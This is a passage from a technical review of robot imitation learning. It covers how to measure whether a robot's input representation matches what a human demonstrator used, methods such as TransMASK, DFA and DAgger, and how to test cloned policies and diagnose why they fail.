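These gains are consistent with the drop at L3 because the tests require different kinds of generalisation. To sort eggs, the robot applies a new rule to movements already in the robot data, whereas replacing a teapot with a tap keeps the purpose but changes the movement. More paired data improved L3 results on real robots but left the gap with L0 about the same. When the number of pretraining tasks rose from 15 to 45, average success increased from 23% to 36% at L3 and from 34% to 48% at L0.

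Forty-five tasks is very little compared with $\pi_{0.5}$'s pretraining, so a much larger set might still close the gap. Starting from $\pi_{0.5}$'s pretrained weights did not close it, as the resulting model still fell from 44% at L0 to 28% at L3. However, that model received only a written description of each video, and its vision-language part stayed frozen during training.

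## Choosing a representation and measuring its match with the human's

Every demonstration records far more information than the demonstrator used. An engineer decides how much of it the policy receives and in what form, which determines the robot's representation, $\phi_R$. Cloning is easiest when $\phi_R$ contains what the human used, $\phi_H$, and little else. Bobu and colleagues propose a score for how closely a candidate representation meets this condition.

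### The alignment score

The score compares the two representations over all the states $s$ that might occur:

$$\psi(\phi_R,\phi_H) = -\min_F \sum_{s}\big\|F^\top\phi_R(o_R)-\phi_H(o_H)\big\|^2 \;-\; \lambda\,\dim(\Phi_R).$$

The matrix $F$ predicts each of the human's features as a weighted sum of the robot's values. The first term adds up the squared errors of the best such matrix. The second applies a penalty $\lambda$, which the engineer sets, for every number in $\phi_R$. Both terms have a minus sign, so the score is at most zero and higher is better.

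The matrix makes "easily recoverable" precise. With enough human labels, a large neural network could translate almost any sufficiently informative $\phi_R$ into $\phi_H$, but human labels are expensive. Bobu and colleagues therefore count only what a linear map can recover, citing experimental work that uses linear maps as a proxy for simple maps. The penalty on dimensions discourages irrelevant numbers, each of which is one more cue that the policy might wrongly rely on.

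Suppose a robot carries a cup past a laptop. The human cares about the cup's tilt and its distance from the laptop, but not about its speed. Measured relative to their averages, the three quantities take these values in four states:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Distance | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Speed | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

With $\lambda = 0.5$, three candidate representations score as follows:

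| Robot's representation | Squared error | Price of dimensions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt and speed | 4 | 1 | −5 |
| Tilt and distance | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Tilt, distance and speed | 0 | 1.5 | −1.5 |

Over these states, distance is uncorrelated with both tilt and speed, so the best linear prediction of distance from them is always 0, which is off by 1 in each state. Including all three quantities removes the error, but the representation then contains a quantity the human ignores.

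The ranking depends on $\lambda$. Tilt alone scores $-4-\lambda$ and the correct pair scores $-2\lambda$, so dropping distance gives a higher score whenever $\lambda$ is above 4. The error also grows with the number of states and changes with the units of the human's features, while the $\lambda$ penalty does neither. A value of $\lambda$ that works for one task is therefore a poor guide for another. Bobu and colleagues used 0.0001 in their own comparisons, and they acknowledge that they have no practical way to find the representation with the best score. For now, the score is more useful for comparing a few candidates than for finding the best one.

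### Where the score can mislead

A linear map can be too strict. In the four states above, distance equals tilt times speed. A policy network can learn to multiply, so it could copy the human perfectly from tilt and speed, the pair with the worst score. The low score means the policy has to learn the multiplication from the demonstrations, which takes more data, not that the information is missing. Also fitting a more flexible map helps to distinguish these two cases. If the flexible map succeeds where the linear one fails, more data or a better encoding may be enough. If both fail with plenty of labels, the robot probably lacks a cue that the human used, and no policy can recover it.

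But a high score does not show that the policy uses the right dimension. Suppose the human's action depends only on distance, and the demonstrations contain only states 1 and 4. Tilt and distance are equal in both. A policy that follows tilt fits every demonstration but chooses the wrong action in states 2 and 3, even though it was given the best-scoring representation. The fine-tuned $\pi_0$ that followed the camera viewpoint instead of its instruction failed in this way, since its input included the instruction.

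The largest difficulty is that nobody can observe $\phi_H$. In the usual procedure, which *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) describes, researchers measure a system, infer its representation from the measurements, and compute the score on the inferred representation. For a person, the measurements might be eye movements or answers to questions. A good score may therefore mean only that the robot's representation matches a poor estimate of the person's.

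*What Matters to You?* (2023) defines alignment by whether the robot's representation, like the person's, places one sequence of images closer to a second than to a third. Comparing similarity judgements in this way does not require the values of the human's features. In the cup example, the person would find state 1 more like state 2, where only distance differs, than like state 4, where tilt differs too. If the representation consists of tilt, distance and speed, any two states differ in two features, so all four are equally far apart. That representation reproduces none of the person's judgements, although its linear score is only half a point below the best. A similarity test penalises an irrelevant feature much more than the linear score does, unless the distance measure gives that feature little weight.

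### Four kinds of representation

Bobu and colleagues sort representations into raw observations, named features, learned embeddings and graphs.

A policy trained on raw observations has to learn which information matters. A single 256-by-256-pixel colour image contains 196,608 numbers, and performing well across varied conditions can take thousands of demonstrations per task. The policy can instead be given named features, which are quantities that someone has defined, such as the height of the gripper above the table. With the right features it has far less to learn, but it cannot use a feature that nobody listed.

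A network can learn an embedding without human labels by solving a substitute task, such as reconstructing the image or predicting the next one. The substitute task determines what the embedding keeps. Reconstruction, for example, rewards the network for preserving the grain of the desk as well as the tilt of the mug. Training on human judgements can instead teach the network directly which differences matter.

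A graph stores objects or steps as nodes and their relations as edges, such as "on top of" between a mug and a table. Related structures break a task into subtasks or record which variables depend on which. People can inspect a graph easily, but building one is laborious because the number of possible relations grows with the square of the number of objects (20 objects form 380 ordered pairs).

| Representation | What it can miss | What it costs people | When to choose it |
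|---|---|---|---|
| Raw observations | Nothing the sensors recorded, but the policy may not find it | Many varied demonstrations | Data are plentiful, or a pretrained model already handles the images |
| Named features | Anything nobody listed | Defining or teaching each feature | A few known quantities decide the action and demonstrations are scarce |
| Embedding without human labels | Details that the substitute task does not reward | Little from users, but the designer must choose the task | There is much unlabelled video of similar scenes |
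| Embedding from human judgements | Differences that the questions never covered | Hundreds of answers, reusable across tasks | People recognise what matters but cannot list it |
| Graph | Objects, relations or steps left out | Building and maintaining the structure | The task is long, its parts are well understood and people must be able to check it |

Few measurements are available to support such a table. Bobu and colleagues found only three studies that compared kinds of representation using a measure similar to their score, and none included graphs. In one, by Tucker and colleagues, an embedding trained on human task data and substitute tasks aligned up to 60% better than raw observations. In the other two, people taught the robot what mattered.

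### Feature traces and similarity questions

In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) had people teach a robot one feature at a time. To teach distance from a laptop, a person places the robot's hand directly above the laptop and then moves it away, producing a *feature trace*. The algorithm assumes that the feature is at its global maximum at the start of the trace and decreases along it. Every pair of states in the trace therefore provides a comparison, without the person giving any numbers. The average trace in their experiments had 31 states, which gives $31 \times 30/2 = 465$ comparisons, and a network learns a function that fits them.

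The features were used to learn rewards instead of policies. When an expert taught the features on a real arm, the alignment error was a third of that from raw input. Twelve novices then taught three features by clicking and dragging a simulated arm. When the robot lacked only one feature, a novice's version of it gave better rewards than learning from raw input. But when all the features came from novices, they had no reliable advantage over raw input.

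That last comparison was uneven because the method with raw input learned from an expert's demonstrations on the physical robot. It is still a good reason to check taught features before building a policy on them. The participants also knew which features to teach, whereas someone who wants a robot to move "comfortably" may not know where such a trace should begin or end.

*Similarity questions* avoid having to name the features. Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SIRL*, show a person three robot movements and ask which two are most alike. If the answer is $A$ and $P$, with $N$ the odd one out, training reduces

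$$\max\big(\|\phi(A)-\phi(P)\|^2-\|\phi(A)-\phi(N)\|^2+\alpha,\;0\big),$$

and the same expression with $A$ and $P$ exchanged. The loss reaches zero when the odd one out is farther away than the similar pair by at least the margin $\alpha$, measured in squared distance.

In a simulated task, each arm movement consisted of 2,037 numbers, and a simulated person judged similarity by four features. With enough answers from this person, a linear map recovered the features better from the SIRL embedding than from embeddings trained by reconstruction or on the person's preferences. With only 100 answers, rewards learned from the SIRL embedding alone were no better than chance. An untrained random network often beat the networks trained on preferences, probably because the trained networks had learned cues that only correlated with what the person preferred.

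Ten people then answered 100 questions each about two features. Their pooled answers produced an embedding twice as predictive of those features as a random network. It worked about as well for a person whose answers the researchers had left out, so one group's answers may work for other users. Some participants found it hard to choose when the movements differed in both features. The researchers had told participants which two features mattered, and say they almost "engineered" the participants' internal representation. The study is therefore better evidence that people can pass on a known $\phi_H$ than that the questions can uncover an unknown one.

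Both methods worked from positions and angles. *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (2024) notes that earlier methods for learning aligned representations from user feedback relied on such low-dimensional states or on hand-defined features. It instead uses people's preferences to align a robot's visual representation.

### Language and gaze

For cloning, a description of the task may be enough to select the inputs. Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions*, call their method LGA. It works in three steps:

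1. Software lists the objects in the image and their properties in words.
2. A language model, GPT-4 in the experiments, reads the task description and decides which of them are relevant.
3. An image editor marks the relevant objects and blanks out everything else.

The policy then learns from the marked image. For "sweep the block without touching the pan", the image has to keep the pan as well as the block, because the human's movement depends on both.

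The researchers tested LGA on 13 simulated tasks, in a world with 29 kinds of object and 81 colours and textures. They trained each policy on 10 to 50 demonstrations. LGA's policies did better than goal-conditioned cloning from the full image at every amount of data. They also held up better when the researchers changed textures or added a distracting object. For comparison, eighteen people selected the relevant features by hand. Their policies performed about as well as LGA's, but selecting the features took them significantly more time.

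The simulator supplied perfect outlines and names for the objects. On a real four-legged Spot robot with an arm, LGA usually succeeded at two fetching and throwing-away tasks after one demonstration of each. Most failures came from wrong or missing object descriptions. Peng and colleagues also assume that software can outline each feature and that words can express it. This is easily true of an object's identity, but not of the exact angle at which a mug begins to spill.

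People can provide gaze data while demonstrating a task, with little extra effort and without describing anything in words. *GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) uses gaze recorded during 1,160 minutes of Atari games and 71 minutes of simulated driving. For each frame, it builds a map with a bright spot where the person was looking, and fainter, wider spots for the frames just before and after. It includes later frames because people tend to look at things shortly before they matter. Gaze is used only during training, when a second loss penalises the difference between this map and the areas where the policy's image network is most active, so the trained policy runs without an eye tracker.

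Banayeeanzade and colleagues' method improved on plain cloning by about 179% more than the next best method did on Atari, and by 76% more in driving. They acknowledge that experts sometimes look at distractions too. Gaze also shows where someone looked but not what information they took from it. A person who looks at a mug may be checking its tilt, its contents or whose mug it is. Combining gaze with a description of the task might narrow down the possibilities.

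All four methods collect human input before or during training. DFA (Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation) collects it after a failure, when the user says which changes in the scene should not have mattered.

### TransMASK and the policy's own sensitivity

In *TransMASK*, Parekh, Culbertson and Losey (2026) try to find the relevant inputs from the demonstrations alone. They start from a policy's *sensitivity* to each input, which is how much the action changes when that input changes slightly. A person who ignores the colour of the table has zero sensitivity to it, so a policy that copies them faithfully should too.

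The method represents the robot's inputs as a vector $s$ of $n$ numbers, multiplies it by a learned $n \times n$ matrix $M$, and gives the policy only the result, $z = Ms$. The weights in each row of $M$ are positive and add up to one, so raising the weight of one input lowers the others. The ordinary cloning loss trains $M$ and the policy together. The training signal for $M$ is the product of the input, the policy's error and the policy's sensitivity to $z$, so prediction errors can shift weight towards more useful inputs.

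Parekh and colleagues illustrate the idea with two inputs, $s_1$ and a noisy copy $s_2 = s_1 + \epsilon$. Suppose the human's action equals $s_1$. A row with weight $w$ on $s_1$ produces

$$z = w s_1 + (1-w)(s_1+\epsilon) = s_1 + (1-w)\epsilon.$$

If the policy outputs $z$, its expected squared error is $(1-w)^2\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. The error is zero only at $w=1$, so training moves the weight away from the copy.

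By the same calculation, if the copy has no noise in the demonstrations, every $w$ fits equally well and the loss does not favour the true cause. If the robot measures the cause less accurately than the copy, training may even favour the copy. A dashboard brake light matches the driver's braking in almost every frame, so a mask trained on this loss could easily keep it. TransMASK therefore seems better suited to removing clutter than to fixing causal confusion in general.

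The experiments mostly tested how well the methods handle clutter. In simulation, a robot arm trained on 100 to 150 demonstrations per task picked up, pushed or rotated one object among four distractors. Its inputs included image features and bounding boxes around objects. The mask learned to keep the robot's own position and the target's box, and to suppress the table and background. TransMASK had the highest success rate on all three tasks in the familiar scene. When the researchers changed the table, the lighting and the objects' appearance, every method's performance fell by at least 45%. TransMASK remained ahead except in pushing with a diffusion policy, where another method, CLASS, did slightly better after training on both scenes.

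On a real robot arm, with 20 to 25 demonstrations per task, TransMASK again did best in the familiar scene. After the researchers covered the table with a white sheet, it clearly beat plain cloning but was only slightly better than CLASS. The overall gain in changed scenes is unclear because Parekh and colleagues report at least 30% in their abstract and about 9% in their introduction.

They attribute much of the drop in simulation to the image features, which mix relevant and irrelevant information in the same numbers. The mask left small weights on some of these features, and their values shifted when the table changed. A mask needs *disentangled* inputs, in which separate numbers describe separate things. The alignment score doesn't test for this. In the cup example, a representation made of tilt plus distance and distance plus speed would recover neither human feature exactly. But one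 made of tilt plus distance and tilt minus distance scores −1, the same as the correct pair, because a matrix can separate the two features. If the human cared only about tilt, no mask could isolate it, because both numbers also contain distance.

Parekh and colleagues also warn that in small datasets, irrelevant inputs can correlate with the actions by chance, and the mask may then keep them. This is a problem because help in choosing a policy's inputs is most needed when the dataset is small.

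*Masked Imitation Learning* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) instead looks for and removes whole types of input, such as one sensor's data, that are useless for the decision and change between environments. *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* (2026), on reinforcement learning, raises the problem that a function that filters observations may itself fail on unfamiliar ones. TransMASK avoids this problem by using the same mask for every input, but that mask cannot change during a task. It has to keep the laptop's position while the robot reaches for the mug, even if the laptop matters only once the robot starts carrying the mug.

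### Large datasets instead of explicit alignment

Many developers of large robot models skip these methods and train directly on images and instructions. They argue that sufficiently varied data makes explicit alignment unnecessary. If people do the same task in hundreds of rooms, the wallpaper no longer predicts the action, so the cloning loss favours the cues that do. Bobu and colleagues' own account gives this argument some support, since it holds that raw observations contain everything the sensors recorded and that their main drawback is the amount of data needed to learn what matters.

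Some recent results are consistent with this. Kareer and colleagues (2025) found that human recordings helped $\pi_{0.5}$ once its pretraining covered most combinations of scenes and tasks. *EgoScale* (2026) reports steady gains with each doubling of human video. In Sobol Mark and colleagues' (2026) mug-swapping task, a policy with a plain history matched one that received selected frames, given enough demonstrations.

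Other results show large models failing to use information they have. Xing and colleagues (2025) tested models trained on Open X-Embodiment's million recordings, and the models still reached for a Coke can instead of the spoon. In *LangForce* (2026), removing the instructions barely lowered a model's benchmark score.

Xing and colleagues argue that the number of recordings is the wrong measure. They point out that vision-language models generalise well after training on fewer than a million images. To measure variety, they converted the first image of each robot recording into a feature vector of length one and computed

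$$S = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-t\|u-v\|^2}\big]}$$

over pairs of vectors $u$ and $v$ from the same dataset, with $t = 20$. The result is 1 if all the images are identical and rises as they spread out. The robot datasets scored far below common image datasets. Even DROID, which its makers collected with variety in mind, was several orders of magnitude lower.

The exponential magnifies such gaps. If every squared distance rose from 0.5 to 1, $S$ would increase by a factor of about 22,000, so the ranking is more informative than the size of the difference. The ranking fits a second finding: images from different robot datasets form separate clusters with little overlap, while those from common image datasets mix. The instructions differ less between datasets than the images do. Xing and colleagues suspect that networks learn the larger visual differences first, which would explain why these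 models respond to the background rather than the instructions.

The two sets of results can be reconciled by looking at how the data grew. Kareer and colleagues increased the combinations of scenes and tasks, whereas Open X-Embodiment added separate collections, each with its own rooms and tasks. Both results suggest that variety helps when it reduces the correlation between the task and its surroundings. To vary relevant and irrelevant factors independently, as Xing and colleagues advise, someone has to decide which factors are relevant, so some of the human's representation enters through the design of the data instead of through features or questions.

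None of the studies here trained the same large model on the same varied data with and without human supervision of its representation, which would directly test whether that supervision helps. LGA and TransMASK used at most 150 demonstrations per task, while the evidence for scale comes from models pretrained on very large collections. Naming the relevant objects or quantities takes little effort and is likely to help when there is a single task with a few dozen demonstrations. With a large pretrained model, the first hours of human effort are probably better spent varying tasks and backgrounds independently.

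## Testing a cloned policy, finding the cause of failure and correcting it

After choosing the data and the representation, an engineer still has to test whether the robot can do the task. The quickest check is to measure the *open-loop error*, the difference between the policy's predictions and the operator's actions on demonstrations kept out of training. A *closed-loop test* lets the policy control the robot and scores the outcome. It takes much longer because someone has to reset the scene after every attempt.

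### Why a low open-loop error proves little

Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, measured the errors of 82 trained models on 25 held-out demonstrations of the ball-and-basket task described earlier and compared these errors with success in 930 attempts on the robot.

Within each type of policy, models with lower error succeeded more often, but error and success both improved with the number of demonstrations, and error predicted success no better than that number did. Among models trained on the same demonstrations, the study found no relation between error and success. Four SmolVLA models trained on 200 demonstrations with different random seeds had errors within about 1% of each other, yet the arm started moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their ten attempts.

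The ranking of policy types by error was nearly the reverse of their ranking by success. Diffusion Policy trained on the original recordings had the lowest error but succeeded in only 3 of 110 attempts. Its error was low partly because the study scored its predictions over 24 steps and ACT's over 100, and predictions get worse further ahead. Comparing SmolVLA with $\pi_{0.5}$ is fairer because the study scored both over 50 steps. With 200 demonstrations their errors were almost equal (4.98 and 5.11), but SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of attempts and $\pi_{0.5}$ in 73%. In attempts where the arm moved, the two policies succeeded equally often.

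Held-out demonstrations could not reveal this failure, because the operator always moved eventually. They also leave out the situations the robot gets into after its own mistakes.

For diffusion and flow policies, the training loss is an even worse guide than the error of the final action. During training, the loss on held-out demonstrations rose two- to fivefold, while the action error stayed level or fell by up to 29%. The loss measures how well the network repairs corrupted demonstrations at every level of noise, not how accurate its final action is. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss would have meant keeping the first one saved in every case. Open-loop error is still worth computing, since a high value can reveal a bug or a failed training run in minutes.

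### Running a closed-loop test

A closed-loop test is easy to bias, because the person running it usually hopes that one policy will win. These steps make that harder:

1. Before the first attempt, write down the starting positions, the time limit and what counts as success.
2. Vary whatever the correct action depends on. In the block task, the block should start on each side equally often.
3. Run every policy from the same starting positions, in random order, and don't tell the person scoring which policy is running.
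4. Record where each failed attempt went wrong.
5. Keep the control rate and the length of the history fixed, since, as Gao and colleagues point out, changing them changes the system under test.

*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes a protocol of this kind from the Toyota Research Institute, with 50 attempts on real robots and 200 in simulation for each combination of task, policy and condition. Cowling recommends reporting failures to start separately from success among the attempts that started. For the block task, the equivalent is to report the choice of arm separately from the grasp.

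### How many attempts are enough

If a policy succeeds in a share $p$ of $n$ independent attempts, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With 15 successes in 30 attempts, the measured rate is 50%, give or take 18 percentage points. With 100 in 200, it is 50%, give or take 7. Halving the margin takes four times as many attempts. The margin on the difference between two policies is larger again, by a factor of $\sqrt2$ if both succeed about half the time:

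| Attempts per policy | Margin on one success rate | Margin on the difference between two |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31 points | 44 points |
| 30 | 18 points | 25 points |
| 50 | 14 points | 20 points |
| 100 | 10 points | 14 points |
| 200 | 7 points | 10 points |

Hardware studies often stop at 10 to 60 attempts, according to *Beyond Binary Success* (2026). With 20 attempts per policy, a policy that leads by 18 percentage points still has more than a one-in-ten chance of being the worse one. Gao and colleagues calculate that reliably distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 attempts per policy.

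The margin shrinks as the success rate approaches 0% or 100%. *RoboLab* (2026) gives a margin of about 19 points for ten attempts when the true rate is near 90%. But the formula fails when every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. It gives a margin of zero for 20 successes in 20 attempts, even though a policy with a true success rate of 83% would get that result once in 40 tests.

Testing two policies from the same starting positions can make a small test more informative. Suppose policy A succeeds from 20 of 30 positions and policy B from 13. If the positions were chosen separately for each policy, equally good policies would differ by at least this much about 7% of the time. Now suppose both policies started from the same 30 positions, and A succeeded from all 13 where B did, plus seven more. If the policies were equally good, all seven differing results would go the same way, in either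 direction, only $2 \times (1/2)^7 = 1.6\%$ of the time.

Other methods save robot time. Gao and colleagues cite a test that cut the number of attempts by up to 32% by checking the evidence as it accumulated and stopping early. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines a few real attempts with many simulated ones.

All of this arithmetic assumes that the attempts are independent and vary in the way the claim requires. For a claim about new objects, the sample size is the number of objects tested. A hundred attempts with one unfamiliar mug give a good estimate of the policy's success rate on that mug, but very little evidence about how it will do with other unfamiliar mugs.

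### Telling four causes of failure apart

Some failures come from faults in the recordings or the equipment, such as idle frames at the start or a badly calibrated joint, and it makes sense to rule these out first. Most of the rest have one of four causes:

| Cause | What usually happens | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little coverage | The robot works near the demonstrated positions but fails elsewhere, or after a small error | Add demonstrations of the same kind from the situations where it fails | Success rises there |
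| A hidden cue | The robot chooses at random, or always makes the more common choice | Reveal the cue, for example by labelling which side the block is on, and retrain | The choice becomes correct |
| A wrong cue | Open-loop error is low, but the robot fails when the background or its own past behaviour differs from the recordings | Change an input that should not matter and leave everything else alone | The robot switches to the behaviour that went with the new value |
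| A poor representation | The robot confuses situations that a person can tell apart in the same images | Probe the representation: train a small model to predict the relevant quantity from the policy's internal features, and a larger one to predict it from the raw input | Only the larger model succeeds |

Changing an irrelevant input is the easiest test because it requires no retraining. The way the policy's action changes helps distinguish a lack of coverage from reliance on a wrong cue. A policy trained in front of only one wallpaper may fail in front of another because the image is unfamiliar. A policy that relies on a wrong cue makes a more specific error, as when the robot in Xing and colleagues' experiment performed the wrong task after they swapped the viewpoints.

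Revealing the cue can also help when the images already contained it but the policy failed to extract it. The probe distinguishes this case from one where the images lack the cue. If even the larger model can't extract the cue after training on plenty of labelled examples, the robot needs another sensor, a longer history or demonstrations of how to search for the cue.

Adding data is the least specific test, and often the most expensive. If the policy improves, the new demonstrations could have filled gaps in coverage, broken the correlation that led the policy to rely on a wrong cue, or helped the network learn a better representation. More of the same data reliably fails only when the human relied on a cue that the learner cannot observe.

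### Asking the user which changes should not matter

Testing irrelevant inputs requires someone to know which inputs are irrelevant, and that can depend on the user. Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, give the example of a household robot that learned to fetch ceramic and metal mugs and crashes when asked for a glass one. Most users would want it to treat the glass mug like the others, but someone who thinks of the glass object as a cup might not. Their method, DFA, asks the user after a failure:

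1. The user watches the failed attempt and demonstrates the correct behaviour once.
2. Software edits the scene, changing properties such as the colour or shape of an object, and runs the policy in each edited version. It looks for the smallest edit that makes the policy act as the user did:

$$\min_{\text{edit}}\ (\text{number of properties changed}) \quad\text{such that}\quad |a_t^{\text{edited}} - a_t^{\text{user}}| < \epsilon \ \text{ at every step } t.$$

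3. The user sees the failed attempt next to the successful one in the edited scene, and says whether the changed property should matter.
4. If it should not, the software copies the user's demonstration with every other value of that property, and the policy trains on the copies.

The last step can turn one demonstration into many. One of the test environments had 81 colours and 29 shapes, so if neither colour nor shape matters, one demonstration could become $81 \times 29 = 2{,}349$.

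Peng and colleagues tested DFA in three simulated environments: moving to a target, opening a door with a key to reach a goal, and placing objects with a robot arm. In a pilot with the arm, five people tried to identify the relevant properties without help, and none did better than chance. In the main study, 20 people each diagnosed 12 failures, first from the failed attempt alone, then with the edited scene as well. Their answers were significantly more accurate with the edited scene in all three environments, and the gain was largest for the arm, which had the most properties to choose from. More accurate answers led to better policies after retraining.

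When the changed property mattered for the assigned task, as colour does in "go to the blue object", participants said so 79% of the time, so they were not simply approving every suggestion. Everyone first answered without seeing the edited scene, so a second look at the same failure may explain part of the gain in accuracy. A program, rather than the users, supplied the corrective demonstrations.

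DFA needs a list of properties that might matter and software that can edit them, which is easier in a simulator than in a cluttered kitchen. DFA can remove a policy's reliance on the mug's material, but it cannot supply information missing from the image, because the user can only identify properties that don't matter. *Leveraging Humans to Detect and Fix Representation Misalignment* (Peng, 2023) also separates failures to infer what the user wants from failures to act correctly when the goal is clear. Editing irrelevant properties does little for the second kind, such as when a robot has never learned how to recover from a bad grasp.

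### DAgger

To learn recovery, the robot needs examples from the situations its own mistakes create. DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), the algorithm by Ross and colleagues, collects them in rounds:

1. The expert demonstrates the task, and a policy trains on the recordings.
2. The policy performs the task while a computer records every input it receives.
3. The expert labels each of those inputs with the action they would have taken.
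4. The new pairs join all the earlier ones, and a new policy trains on the whole collection.
5. After repeating steps 2 to 4, the engineer keeps the policy that performs best in validation.

In early rounds the expert can take some of the actions, so that a poor policy does not spend all its time in situations a better one would never reach. Ross and colleagues prove that after enough rounds, at least one of the policies satisfies

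$$J(\pi_H) - J(\hat\pi) \le uH\varepsilon_N + O(1).$$

As before, $H$ is the number of steps and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can increase the total loss if the expert then takes over. The new term, $\varepsilon_N$, is the lowest average error that any single policy in the learner's class could achieve on the inputs from all $N$ rounds. The bound is therefore useful only if some policy in the class can reproduce most of the expert's labels.

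One test of DAgger used the racing game Super Tux Kart, with a person steering as the expert on a track that floats in space. Extra laps from the expert did not help ordinary cloning, because the laps were nearly identical and rarely showed how to get away from the edge. With DAgger and about 1,000 labelled images per round, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds.

In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The clone often got stuck against obstacles, where it had no examples to follow. Policies trained with DAgger also reached those positions, but the planner labelled them with the right actions, so the policies learned to get free. They could learn from the planner even though it had access to the game's full internal state, presumably because the screen shows most of what determines a good jump.

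### Learning from interventions

Labelling is harder for people than for a planning program. A driver who turns the wheel while the policy steers gets no response from the car, and may react late and then turn too far. It is also dangerous to let a bad policy keep driving a real vehicle just to collect labels.

In *intervention learning*, the person watches the robot, takes control when something goes wrong, brings it back to safety and then lets the policy continue. An earlier method, HG-DAgger, trains only on the actions the person takes while in control. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) argue in *Learning from Interventions* that the rest of the recording is also informative, because the robot's behaviour was probably good enough when the person left it alone, and the situation just before they took over was probably bad.

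Expert Intervention Learning uses when and how a person intervenes to constrain a learned value for each action in each situation. The values of the robot's actions must be above a threshold while the person leaves it alone and below that threshold just before the person steps in. During the intervention, the person's action must have a higher value than the alternatives. The robot then chooses actions with high values, so it learns both to stay away from the edge of the track and to return from it. In tests with a simulated and a real car, it learned to avoid collisions from a few hundred samples of expert control, or about one minute of driving.

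The method treats a supervisor's inaction as approval, so if the supervisor is distracted, the robot learns that its mistakes are acceptable. "Good enough" is also a lower standard than the expert's own driving. Spencer and colleagues openly accept this lower standard, because learning the best action in every state would require the expert to label all of them.

### What a better-informed corrector cannot teach

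Corrections fix a lack of coverage and can also prevent latching, in which a policy treats its own past actions as evidence of what the demonstrator knew. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) explains that latching disappears if the learner takes all the actions during data collection and the expert only labels them. The expert's correct label then follows a wrong first action, so the policy learns that its own choice is not evidence of what the expert knew.

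More rounds of DAgger can't remove the error caused by a cue that is hidden from the robot. Suppose the block is on the left in 70% of trials, and the person correcting the robot can see it but the robot's opening image doesn't show it. Each round adds more copies of that image, 70% of them labelled "left hand" and 30% "right hand". Any policy that always picks the same hand for that image contradicts at least 30% of the labels, so $\varepsilon_N$ for this decision stays at 0.3 or more however many rounds the engineer runs. The person also never labels the image "lean over and look", because they can already see the block.

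*Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2024) proves that copying a fully informed expert can be suboptimal even when each observation carries some information about the hidden state. In such cases, the cloned policy samples actions in proportion to how likely each state is, when it would do better to commit to one action.

The simplest remedy is to show the corrector only the robot's camera feed, as in the check recommended before data collection. A corrector who cannot see the block then has to make the robot look for it. If the corrector is a program that needs full information, the engineer can instead add information to the policy's input. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) gives the policy its past observations and a planned sequence computed from the initial scene.

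A robot's actions can also reveal some hidden properties. Lifting an object, for example, shows how heavy it is. At run time, the method in *Scouting the Dynamics Gap* (2026) adjusts a small set of numbers until a model correctly predicts the results of the robot's recent actions, then passes those numbers to the policy, whose weights stay fixed. This helps only if the robot's ordinary actions happen to reveal the property.

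### Systematic errors in human corrections

Even people with the right information can give bad labels. In *MIND MELD* (2022), Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues studied drivers who corrected a simulated car while the policy steered it. The drivers differed mainly in whether they turned the wheel too far or not far enough, and whether they reacted late or acted early. Each person was fairly consistent, so software could learn that person's pattern of errors and correct for it.

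The researchers recorded 16 drives, some good and some bad, and used a path planner to calculate the best steering at each moment. Seventy-six people gave corrections for these drives, and a network learned to predict the difference between each person's correction and the best one. It used the corrections just before and after that one, along with a short list of numbers describing the person's style. A new user corrects the same drives, and the software fits only the style numbers.

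Another 42 people then taught a car to reach an orange ball without hitting obstacles, using MIND MELD, DAgger and ordinary cloning in random order. MIND MELD brought their corrections 38% closer to the best steering on the recorded drives. Its policies reached the ball 2.1 times as often as DAgger's and 2.6 times as often as those from ordinary cloning. The advantage over DAgger was larger for people who reacted late. Participants also reported a lower workload with MIND MELD than with DAgger, although they did the same job with both methods.

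Unlike Counter-BC, described earlier, MIND MELD can detect an error that every teacher makes in the same way, because its recorded drives come with known correct answers. Its main drawback is that someone has to build such tasks for each kind of robot. Most participants were students, and the study did not test whether a person's style stays the same over weeks. The method also does not solve the hidden-cue problem. It can correct the timing of a driver's response to a horn, but the policy still receives no audio.

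### Restoring the search with a reward

If nobody demonstrates a search, the robot has to discover it, and for that it needs some measure of success. ADVISOR, the algorithm by Weihs and colleagues, imitates the teacher where the student can reproduce the teacher's choice and learns from a reward elsewhere. Its loss in state $s$ is

$$w(s)\,L_{\text{imitation}} + \big(1 - w(s)\big)\,L_{\text{reward}}, \qquad w(s) = e^{-\alpha d(s)}.$$

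To find $d(s)$, ADVISOR trains a second policy on the student's inputs by imitation alone and measures its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the teacher. In the coded-door task, the teacher always opens the best of the other three doors, while the imitator gives each of them a probability of one third, so $d = \ln 3 \approx 1.1$. With $\alpha = 4$, the weight on imitation is about 0.01, and the student learns almost entirely from the reward. Where the imitator gives the teacher's action a probability of 99%, the weight is about 0.96.

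In that task, ADVISOR found the code and scored the full 1 point. Training on reward alone scored 0, and the usual combinations of imitation and reward scored −0.17. Starting with imitation can hurt here because the student has to unlearn the habit of opening the wrong doors before it can find the code by chance.

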